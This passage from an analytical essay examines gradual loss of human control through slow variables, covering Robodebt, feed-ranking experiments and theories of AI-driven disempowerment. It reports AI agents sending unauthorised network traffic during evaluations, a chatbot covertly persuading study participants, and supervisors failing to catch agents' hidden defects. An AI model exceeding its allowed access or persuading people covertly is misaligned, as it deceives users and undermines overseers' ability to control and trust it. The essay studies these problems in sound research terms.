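The political scientist David Easton distinguished between specific support, which is satisfaction with what the present authorities are doing, and diffuse support, which is a reservoir of goodwill that helps people accept decisions they dislike. Diffuse support is the better candidate for a slow variable, but the Pew question mixes the two. A sharp fall in the Pew measure may reflect only an election, and a run of popular presidents could hide a years-long decline in goodwill.

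### Where the comparison with soil fails

Organic matter is a physical stock that few farmers would want to reduce, whereas trust is a judgement about how someone else behaves. If an agency starts to lie, people are right to trust it less. Bell links the American decline in trust to the Vietnam War, the Watergate scandal and a worsening economy, so at least some of the decline was a reasonable response to what the government had done.

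High trust is therefore a poor target. An agency ordered to keep its trust score at 60 per cent could improve its work, but it might find it easier to hide its mistakes. Publicity would then compensate for poor work as fertiliser compensates for degraded soil. The slow variable that needs protection is probably trustworthiness, which includes an institution's ability to find and correct its own errors. Surveys of trust measure trustworthiness only indirectly.

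Trust could still have a threshold. If people who distrust an agency stop giving it accurate information, its work may get worse, giving them more reason to distrust it. The American series doesn't show such a threshold, and trust recovered from 25 per cent in 1980 and from 22 per cent in 1994.

### How Robodebt turned averages into debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme automated decisions about people who had little power to object. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and aimed to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services compared the income recipients had reported with the income their employers had reported to the tax office.

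Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but an employer's figure could cover a whole year. If the two sources disagreed and the recipient didn't explain why, the system divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as the person's real income.

An example with simplified, invented rules shows the error. A student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then studies for 13 fortnights with no earnings and correctly receives benefits. Averaging her income over the year gives $500 a fortnight. If recipients may earn $100 a fortnight and lose 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar, the system calculates that she received $200 too much in each of the 13 fortnights. Although she owes nothing, it bills her $2,600 plus a 10 per cent penalty, for a total of $2,860.

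Peter Whiteford, a policy researcher who had analysed the method for the later inquiry, explained in The Conversation that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 it compared debts based on averaging with manual calculations, and just over 95 per cent of them differed, according to a summary by Australia's Attorney-General's Department (2023).

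The department had matched income records before, but staff used a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. They reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for details. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces these figures from the inquiry's overview.

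Recipients now had to prove they owed nothing for periods up to about five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so officials could have expected the system to average the incomes of most of the others. By late January 2017, the system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online process.

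According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the judgment that approved the first settlement with victims, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

### Why correction took years

People noticed the errors soon after the full launch, but the government took far longer to stop and repair them.

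| Date | Event | Time from full launch |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers warn that averaging may not fit the law | nearly 2 years before |
| December 2016 | News media report many false debts | 3 months |
| August 2018 | Outside lawyers advise in a draft that the law does not permit averaging | almost 2 years |
| November 2019 | Government stops raising debts from averaging alone | just over 3 years |
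| May 2020 | Government announces refunds | 3 years 8 months |
| July 2023 | Royal commission, a formal public inquiry, reports | almost 7 years |
| July 2028 | Projected end of compensation payments | almost 12 years |

The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017. Instead, ministers attacked its critics in the media. Officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, and ministers then cited the Ombudsman's favourable report as proof that the scheme was legal.

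Members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging. The department corrected those debts but kept using the method for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients couldn't learn from them. As on the toy farm, small corrections let the system keep running with its underlying fault.

It took even longer to establish what officials had known. In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The commission then published thousands of documents, which gave victims grounds for a new claim that certain officials had known or had been recklessly indifferent. The government settled the claim before trial. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) approved up to $475 million in compensation, on top of about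 $112 million from the first settlement.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and made 57 recommendations. It wanted agencies that automate decisions to explain the process in plain language, offer a clear way to seek review and let independent experts examine the rules. It also suggested a body with the power to audit such systems.

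Robodebt strongly supports the view that targets and incentives are to blame. The program used simple arithmetic, and the pressure to save money came from ministers. But automation greatly increased the damage. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, staff using the same faulty rule would have needed almost 22 years to reach 433,000 people. When an error continues until someone stops it, the number of victims depends on the processing rate multiplied by the time taken to stop the error. Automation raised the rate, and officials delayed the response by concealing the problem.

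### Harm to recipients and trust in general

Beach refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts, and the new settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after losing someone close to them in this way. *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the royal commission, concluded that the scheme had made many recipients less willing to trust or deal with government services.

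An effect on the general public is much harder to find. In the Australian Election Study, which surveys voters after each federal election, the share who thought people in government could be trusted fell from 43 per cent in 2007 to 26 per cent in July 2016, two months before Robodebt's full launch. It was 25 per cent in 2019 and 30 per cent in 2022. The large fall therefore came before the full launch, and trust barely changed while the scheme was running.

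A national survey could easily miss the damage Robodebt did to trust. The 433,000 people directly affected were a little over 2 per cent of Australian adults. If about a quarter of them trusted the government beforehand and all of those stopped, the national figure would drop by about 0.6 percentage points, and a survey of a few thousand people can't detect so small a change. Robodebt may also have reduced trust among people who merely read about it, but the election surveys can't separate that effect from the effects of other events in those years.

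To measure the effect properly, researchers would have needed to ask the same people about trust before and after they received a notice, and compare them with similar people who didn't receive one. This would have shown how much trust the victims lost and whether refunds restored it.

### Experiments on social media feeds

Feed ranking reaches far more people than Robodebt did, and researchers can study it by changing what randomly chosen users see. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to replace some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

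Users with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. Yet the researchers found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Critics later pointed out that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so its usual ranking might have had a different effect.

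Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed the feed more selectively in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They studied 1,256 users of X for ten days during the 2024 US campaign, without the company's help. A browser extension used a language model to find posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and moved them up or down the feed. Users who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party, and users who saw more felt colder. The shift was about 2 points on a 100-point scale, which the researchers compared to around three years of ordinary change in the United States.

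The results of the two experiments are compatible, because a chronological feed changes many things at once while the extension targeted one kind of post. The ten-day reranking experiment shows that the order of posts can affect hostility between parties, but not how long the effect lasts or whether years of exposure would increase it. Hostility towards another party is also different from distrust of courts, agencies or elections.

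### Whether switching the algorithm off reverses its effect

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to testing hysteresis. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active US users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. The main results cover 4,965 people. Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants used the ranked feed and 24 per cent the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching in either direction.

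| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Finds investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

All the effects of switching on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching off were. The group that tested switching off was about three times as large, so a full reversal should have been easy to see. The figures in the table rule out a reversal as large as the original shift for each of the three political attitudes, but they don't rule out a small one. Neither switch significantly affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

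Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. A chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, so the activists would stay in it after the algorithm was turned off. The list of followed accounts works like a slow variable because the algorithm changes it gradually, it affects what people see every day, and turning off the algorithm doesn't restore the old list.

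This looks like hysteresis, but the researchers tested switching the algorithm on and switching it off with different people. People who had chosen the chronological feed may have been easier to influence than those who had stayed with X's default. Users of the ranked feed may also have had it for years, and seven weeks may be too short for its effects to fade. A direct test would switch the algorithm on for one group, switch it off again, and track their opinions for several months. It could also ask some users to unfollow the accounts they had added, to test whether following those accounts makes the effects persist.

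In a summary of the research, the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions about current issues may shift quickly, while deeper political identities take much longer than a few weeks to change. Diffuse support for institutions might be similarly slow to change, but this is a guess, because the experiment didn't measure trust in institutions.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion in an experiment with 3,160 people. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, a chatbot argued against the user's view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. If small influences added up, the weeks of covert argument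 should have had the larger effect.

The small covert effect is evidence that subtle pressure on opinion does not necessarily accumulate. The effect may have been small because the topic did not come up often, in which case a chatbot that raised the subject itself might have a larger effect. Open persuasion is clearly powerful in the short run. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading AI models persuaded people more effectively than standard campaign advertisements.

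*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports an experiment in which an AI chatbot reduced polarisation by 20 points, an effect that persisted for a month. Persuasive AI therefore doesn't always divide people in the way critics fear. But a month is short compared with the decades over which trust in American government fell.

### What short trials can show about slow change

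Suppose that some technology lowers trust by 3.25 points a year, as fast as the American decline between 1964 and 1980. After eight weeks the difference would be only half a point. For an opinion on which people are about evenly divided, each of the two groups in a trial needs roughly

n = 4/d²

people, where d is the difference as a fraction. This gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. With d at 0.005, each group needs about 160,000 people. If the technology lowers trust by 1 point a year, each needs about 1.7 million. Asking people the same question before the trial reduces these numbers, but probably not by enough to make such a trial practical.

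A more typical trial with 2,500 people in each group can reliably detect a difference of about 4 points. A 4-point drop over eight weeks equals 26 points a year, eight times as fast as the American decline. A trial that finds no difference can therefore rule out a sudden collapse of trust, but not a slow decline that would matter a great deal after twenty years.

Short trials with positive results are also hard to extrapolate. Eight weeks of data can't show whether the 1-point effect of covert persuasion would repeat every eight weeks and reach 65 points in a decade, stop at 1 point, or fade when the user changes chatbots.

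Some problems would remain even with a larger sample. Newspapers and politicians adapt to ranked feeds, which changes what everyone reads, including people in the comparison group. A trial that changes the feeds of a few thousand users doesn't remove these effects. Most participants have also used social media for years, so any lasting damage may have occurred before the trial began.

Researchers can partly avoid these problems by studying technologies that reach different places at different times. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) compared the spread of mobile internet with surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. On average, approval of the government fell as access grew, but only where governments didn't censor the internet. Better access also made people more aware of actual corruption. The study measures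 confidence directly over a decade, but it can't separate the effect of ranking algorithms from that of internet access as a whole. The results also suggest that some people lost confidence because they were better informed, and their confidence shouldn't be restored by withholding information.

### Whether AI is destroying institutions

In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue that the design of current AI systems tends to destroy civic institutions such as universities, the free press and the rule of law, because these systems erode expertise, short-circuit decisions and isolate people. Institutions adapt because people inside them argue, object and take responsibility. An agency that gets a finished answer from a machine may skip those steps, and after some years it may have nobody left who can tell when the answer is wrong.

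*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes a mechanism that depends more directly on speed. AI makes it easy to write a plausible submission to a government agency, but the agency's capacity to read submissions stays limited. A million polite submissions that follow every rule could overwhelm its staff, even if none is fraudulent. Improving how each AI model behaves wouldn't help, because the problem is the volume of submissions.

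Sceptics can reply that trust in government in the United States had already fallen to 25 per cent by 1980, before the World Wide Web existed. Since chatbots became popular in late 2022, Pew's figure has moved between 16 and 22 per cent, much as it did in the previous decade. Government Executive's *Let's play a drinking game* (2026) adds that trust has also declined in other institutions and other countries, so any explanation has to account for those declines too.

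Trust hasn't fallen in every institution, either. *A Crisis of Political Trust?* (Valgarðsson, Jennings and colleagues, 2025) combined more than 3,000 surveys from 143 countries. In democracies, trust in parliaments fell by about 9 points between 1990 and 2019, while trust in the police rose by about 13. If digital technology were reducing trust in all institutions, trust in the police should have fallen too. People may instead be reacting to how particular institutions behave.

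I think the sceptics are right that AI can't explain most of the recorded fall in trust. But their evidence is a weaker guide to the future, or to the quality of institutions, which is Hartzog and Silbey's main concern. The survey data from 143 countries end before agencies could use today's AI systems, and an agency can be losing expertise for years before the public notices. Robodebt partly supports both sides. Automation removed staff who might have checked the debts, much as Hartzog and Silbey would expect. But the government still employed lawyers who understood the problem, and its leaders chose to ignore them.

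## Whether this is a separate way of losing human control

People held the positions of authority in all the cases so far. Ministers set the cod quota, farmers chose what to irrigate, and an elected government ran Robodebt. Whether they had lost control depends on how control is defined, and many writers on AI never define it.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as people's ability to set goals they could plausibly achieve and then achieve them reliably. Control in this sense doesn't require power over machines, and people can lose it without any AI gaining it, since a disruptive system can keep them from getting what they want. To achieve a goal, people have to sense what is happening, decide and intervene, with enough reach and reaction time to deal with whatever gets in the way.

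The definition in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) adds a deadline by requiring that identifiable people be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it and stop the process while that can still change the outcome.

For a slow variable, the two definitions can be combined. People control it if they can notice a change, understand it, decide what to do, and act while action can still work without doing unbearable harm. The limit on harm is needed because a government can nearly always do something. Canada was always able to close its cod fishery, but when it did so in 1992, tens of thousands of people lost their jobs.

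Chin and colleagues add that control is relative to a particular group and level. A Kansas irrigator can have complete control of a well while the district can't stop the water table from falling.

### Losing control while every system obeys

Erosion of a slow variable can weaken all four abilities even when nothing malfunctions. The ability to notice is usually the first to weaken. Chin and colleagues list lagging indicators among the ways sensing can fail, and compensation can make an indicator lag for a very long time, as the harvest did on the toy farm.

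Understanding a slow variable such as soil condition depends on people who have worked with it for years. If a program takes over the daily judgement, fewer people learn how the soil behaves, and those who remember it in better condition retire. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar loss among people who supervise AI agents, who may eventually lack the skills to judge the agents' output. Slow variables are even harder to judge, because a whole career may cover only a small part of the decline.

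Deciding to act becomes harder as people come to rely on the good years. Companies in New Brunswick built mills, and farmers in Kansas pay extra for land with water under it. When the decline becomes clear, the remedy hurts people who know what they will lose, while many of those it would help are children. Canadian ministers had full legal authority over the cod quota, but they set it well above what scientists advised.

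The ability to act may be the last part of control that people lose. But a small cut made early can achieve what a complete halt can't later, and once a system has crossed a threshold with strong hysteresis, even a complete halt may change little within a lifetime.

Every program can do exactly what its owner asked. Chin and colleagues would describe the fault as poor alignment between goals at different levels. A steady harvest is supposed to serve a higher goal, such as a farm that can still feed the owner's grandchildren, and a program can meet the harvest goal in a way that defeats the higher one.

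### From "faster" to "out of control"

It is tempting to say that people lose control because machines change things faster than people can respond. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis published in October, show that this doesn't follow. They describe a gap

G = C_AI − C_control

between what AI systems can do that matters and the capacity of developers, governments and safeguards to monitor, constrain and interrupt them. The gap widens when the first term grows faster than the second. Nobody has a common scale for the two terms, so Sienicki and Sienicki treat the formula as a way of thinking and don't try to measure it.

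A mismatch in timing occurs when important changes reach users more often than people can complete a response. This alone doesn't mean the gap is widening. A change may be small, existing restrictions may already cover it, or a company may hold it back until the safeguards are ready. A gap can also widen for some time and stay within a safe margin, or it may have been dangerous from the start without ever changing.

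Suppose a company changes its system every month, and a regulator needs three months to assess each change and respond. If the regulator's staff can work on several changes at once, they fall three changes behind and stay there. If they can handle only one at a time, they finish four of the twelve changes each year, and the backlog grows by eight. The timing mismatch is the same in both cases, so the result depends on how much work the regulator can do in total.

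Rosenbacke and colleagues reach a similar view. They want AI laboratories to publish how long each new system took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it, but they don't think checking must be faster than building. They are more concerned about "review debt", which builds up when a laboratory moves to its next system before anyone has properly assessed the last one's problems.

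### The response-time condition

For a slow variable, the interval between decisions is the wrong thing to compare with human response time. People lose control when the time left before costly or irreversible damage is shorter than the time they need to respond. In symbols, this happens when

(S − S_c)/v < n + d + a

S is the present level of the variable, S_c is the level at which the damage becomes costly or irreversible, and v is the speed of the decline. The terms on the right are the years people need to notice the decline (n), agree on a remedy (d) and make it work (a).

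The next example is a coastal farming district, again with invented numbers. If its water table falls by 12 metres, seawater will enter the wells, and removing the salt would take generations. The water table is now falling by 0.4 metres a year, so the district has 30 years. People start to worry once it has fallen 2 metres, which takes 5 years. They need 6 years to agree on cuts in pumping, and the cuts take 9 years to stop the fall. In this simplified example, the water table keeps falling at the same rate until then.

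| Situation | Years left | Years to notice | Years to agree | Years for cuts to work | Margin in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present pumping | 30 | 5 | 6 | 9 | +10 |
| Water falls twice as fast | 15 | 2.5 | 6 | 9 | −2.5 |
| Present pumping, but good harvests hide the fall until it reaches 8 metres | 30 | 20 | 6 | 9 | −5 |
| Water falls twice as fast, and sensors raise the alarm at 1 metre | 15 | 1.25 | 6 | 9 | −1.25 |
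| Water falls twice as fast, and people have agreed the cuts in advance | 15 | 2.5 | 0 | 9 | +3.5 |

This calculation doesn't include how many decisions the pumps' controllers make each day. Automation matters if it increases pumping or hides the fall in the water level. Either is enough to lose the wells, but automation can also help. When the water falls twice as fast, better sensors save little more than a year, while agreeing on the cuts in advance saves six. Stock exchanges also decide their response in advance, by setting circuit breakers that halt trading.

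In the second row, the district agrees on cuts after 8.5 years, with 6.5 years left. It might still save the wells by stopping all pumping immediately, but many farms would fail. The district can still act, but it has lost the ability to control the outcome without unbearable harm.

The condition is only as reliable as the estimate of S_c. If seawater would enter after a fall of 8 metres, the district has 20 years left even at present pumping, and no margin. For a variable that declines without a threshold, someone has to choose how much damage counts as serious, which is partly a value judgement. Nobody has established what S_c would be for public trust.

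### Too slow, or not understanding

Supervisors of AI can fail because they lack time or because they don't understand what they are looking at. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat these as separate problems. AI systems may be more capable than people can explain, and companies may also build them faster than anyone can check. The researchers consider the lack of time a choice, since companies in a race could decide to allow more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) similarly divides the capacity for oversight into understanding and the resources for exercising control, such as staff and monitoring tools.

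Some recent work is mainly about people having too little time to check AI output. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human reviewers long before any of it is too difficult for experts. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports that military officers approved targets proposed by an AI system in as little as twenty seconds, which they spent mostly on confirming one demographic characteristic.

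*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a different problem among 36 people who supervised AI agents. The supervisors ran tests and inspected the results, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Some misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. More time might not have helped, because they already thought they had checked enough.

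Slow variables seem closer to this second case. A farmer has decades to look at the soil, but may study the harvest figures every evening and never take the soil sample that would reveal the problem. Canada's fisheries scientists made a similar mistake with the cod catch rate.

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a version of the same delay that lasted about two months. In May 2026, engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents during internal evaluations, but they didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. With a slow variable, such a delay can last for decades.

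Lack of time may still contribute indirectly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents produce more than people can review. Reviewers get tired, trust the output too much and stop thinking independently, possibly long before anything visibly fails. A water manager who has to approve 300 pump adjustments a day might have no time to study the aquifer, even if there are thirty years left to save it. This is an inference, and probably the most plausible way for the speed of decisions to affect a slow variable when total pumping stays the same. Automation could equally give the manager more time to study the aquifer. Researchers could test this by checking whether managers commission more or fewer long-term surveys after they automate daily work.

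People who have both time and understanding can still fail. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) says that reviewers also need evidence, authority and protection within their organisation, and calls arrangements that only look like control "fictional human oversight". Kansas irrigators, for example, knew their aquifer was falling long before any of them agreed to pump less. In the condition, failures of understanding lengthen n and failures of authority lengthen d, so either can use up time that seemed plentiful at the start.

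### Kulveit and colleagues: institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known account of gradual loss of control, though it has little to do with ecology. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who might refuse an order.

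If AI does most work more cheaply than people, institutions depend less on people. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can ignore their citizens because they don't rely on taxing them. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a company that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't. The overall system can drift away from what people want even while each AI follows its instructions.

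Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people notice a problem in one institution and use another to correct it, this can simply move the problem. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost a job, citizens come to depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them.

The argument is supported by historical analogies, but its central claim is untested. Oil states show that governments can become less responsive when they need less from citizens, but machines haven't yet replaced citizens on anything like the scale the argument requires. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for patterns of disempowerment in real-world chatbot use and links them to this argument. It describes how teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well. That link also depends on such teams becoming common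 and outcompeting people who work alone.

### Kasirzadeh: harms that accumulate until a shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses language closer to that of ecology. It contrasts a sudden AI catastrophe with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals break into household devices. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer trust the same information can't organise a response. None of the earlier harms would have destroyed civilisation on its own.

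The scenario resembles the lake that a storm turns murky, except that people can see the early harms. Someone who loses a job or has a device hacked knows something is wrong. When a slow variable erodes while harvests stay good, people may have nothing to complain about until late in the process.

Kasirzadeh also offers an argument, and acknowledges that researchers still need to model these feedbacks and check the models against history and experiments. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that so many interacting harms are impossible to track, and answers that this complexity is a reason to monitor society more closely. Erosion of soil or groundwater is easier to test for, because researchers can name the quantity in advance and measure it.

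### Sahoo: attention drawn to visible crises

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) explains why governments might neglect slow variables. It imagines a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. In that world, information systems promote whatever attracts attention, so governments deal with visible crises and postpone work on hidden structural risks. Experts in prevention move to emergency work or leave. As human judgement weakens and looks slow and expensive, officials hand more decisions to AI, and the values built into those systems become hard to change.

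Sahoo puts part of this into an equation for human decision-making capacity, C:

next year's C = C × (1 − δD − α)

D is the share of decisions delegated to AI, δ is the yearly loss caused by delegation, and α is a further loss that applies only when the capacity goes unused. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, based on research on outsourcing and forgotten skills. At these values, with full delegation and no use, capacity falls by 17 per cent a year and halves in less than four years.

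In Sahoo's simulations, capacity becomes impossible to restore after 15 to 20 years with the standard settings, and after 40 to 50 years with milder ones. Sahoo considers this result robust because it appears under every setting. But the equation has no term for rebuilding capacity, so capacity can only stay level or fall. Changing the settings can't test the irreversibility, because it comes from the equation's form.

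Of the three accounts, only Sahoo's includes a statistical case study. US federal spending on what the study classifies as prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation, and didn't recover when the economy did. That fits the idea that crises crowd out prevention. But the paper also gives these sums as 86 and 52 per cent of all federal spending, which can't be right for a government that spends trillions of dollars a year. The percentages may refer only to the two categories being compared. One country's budget is weak evidence in any case, and the study doesn't show that AI caused the change.

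### The missing opposition

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include only feedbacks that make things worse. In both, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although people usually argue, organise and fight over a new technology. Their resistance could slow the process, reverse it or cause a different kind of crisis.

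Jedlička's objection also applies to claims about slow variables. Farmers in Sheridan County, Kansas, eventually agreed to pump less, and inshore fishers complained about the cod years before the collapse. But people need to see a loss before they oppose it, and few will organise while harvests are good. The objection is therefore strongest where the decline is public, as it was in Sheridan County, and weaker where compensation hides it.

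### Four tests of distinctness

Erosion of slow variables could reasonably count as a separate way of losing human control if it could happen without machines replacing people or AI being misaligned, left distinct observable signs, and needed its own remedy. The table compares it with the other accounts.

| Test | Erosion of slow variables | Kulveit and colleagues | Kasirzadeh | Sahoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
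| Must machines replace people? | No | Yes | No, though lost jobs add to the harm | Partly: people keep their offices but make fewer real decisions |
| Must the AI disobey or have hostile goals? | No | No | No | No |
| What would observers see? | Steady output, rising inputs and a falling slow variable | AI taking a growing share of income and decisions | Harms in several sectors that make one another worse | Prevention experts leaving, and fewer challenges to AI advice |
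| What is the main remedy? | Measure the slow variable and limit the pressure on it | Preserve human influence over institutions | Share monitoring across sectors | Protect budgets for prevention and time for deliberation |

Erosion clearly passes the test about replacement, because skippers still caught the cod and foresters still ordered the spraying. The fact that people kept these roles also separates erosion from the main argument of Kulveit and colleagues, although *Who's in Charge?* describes a related process in which people remain part of the team.

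None of the gradual accounts needs a disobedient AI, so the misalignment test separates erosion only from stories in which a machine turns against people. The result also depends on what "misalignment" means. A program that ruins the soil while meeting its yield target is aligned with its instructions but not with what its owner ultimately wants.

The observable signs are more distinctive. We could learn little about who governs a country from a rise in fertiliser use per tonne of grain, or about topsoil from the share of income going to AI. But the same rise in fertiliser use can occur on a farm run entirely by hand, so it can't show on its own that automation is to blame.

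The remedies also overlap. A protected prevention budget like the one Sahoo proposes could pay for soil surveys, and the sector monitors that Kasirzadeh wants could track aquifers. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. These measures might protect people's influence, but they wouldn't raise a water table unless people used that influence to limit pumping.

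### The case for a separate route

A country could follow all the advice of Kulveit and colleagues and still ruin its farmland. People would keep their jobs, a person would sign every important decision, and elections would work well. Farmers would use excellent software to keep yields high, and voters would be pleased with cheap food. After fifty years, the soil could be poor and the wells salty. Citizens could then vote for better soil, but it would not recover in their lifetimes. They would have lost the ability to get something they badly want, even though institutions still needed them and machines did as instructed.

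This loss of control has a physical cause that the other accounts don't require. Its timing depends on how quickly soil forms or an aquifer refills, which no reform can speed up very much. A government that looked only for signs of AI taking over decisions would miss it, so officials have a practical reason to treat it separately, even if most of the theory is old.

### The case for a contributing process

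That example is strong, but AI is hardly necessary to it. Fishing fleets and forestry agencies lost control of slow variables without making decisions at machine speed. The distinct part of the mechanism may therefore be an old problem of resource management, separate from AI risk, that automation sometimes makes worse and sometimes helps to solve.

Losing an aquifer is also very different from losing influence over society. Sienicki and Sienicki count human disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and have no realistic way to restore it. None of the soil, water or fish cases comes close to that. A region with ruined wells can buy food, pipe in water or change its economy, as long as its institutions still work.

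For erosion to become a loss of control over society, it would probably have to damage those institutions or their capacity to respond, and the rival accounts explain that step. Sahoo's explains why officials don't look at the slow variable, Kasirzadeh's explains how several weakened systems could fail together, and Kulveit and colleagues' explains why an institution might stop caring whether people are harmed. Kulveit and colleagues also worry about a speed mismatch, in which AI could speed up cultural change until people have too little time to develop "antibodies" against harmful ideas. They call for research into thresholds beyond which human influence is critically weakened, and suggest borrowing from systems ecology.

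On present evidence, this second case is stronger. Erosion is a distinct way to lose control of a particular resource, with its own signs and remedy, but it seems to be only one of several processes that could contribute to disempowering a whole society. The main exception might be the erosion of institutions' ability to find and correct their own errors. Automation could slowly weaken that ability even while services ran smoothly and all the officials were still at work, and people would then be losing what they need to respond to every other decline.
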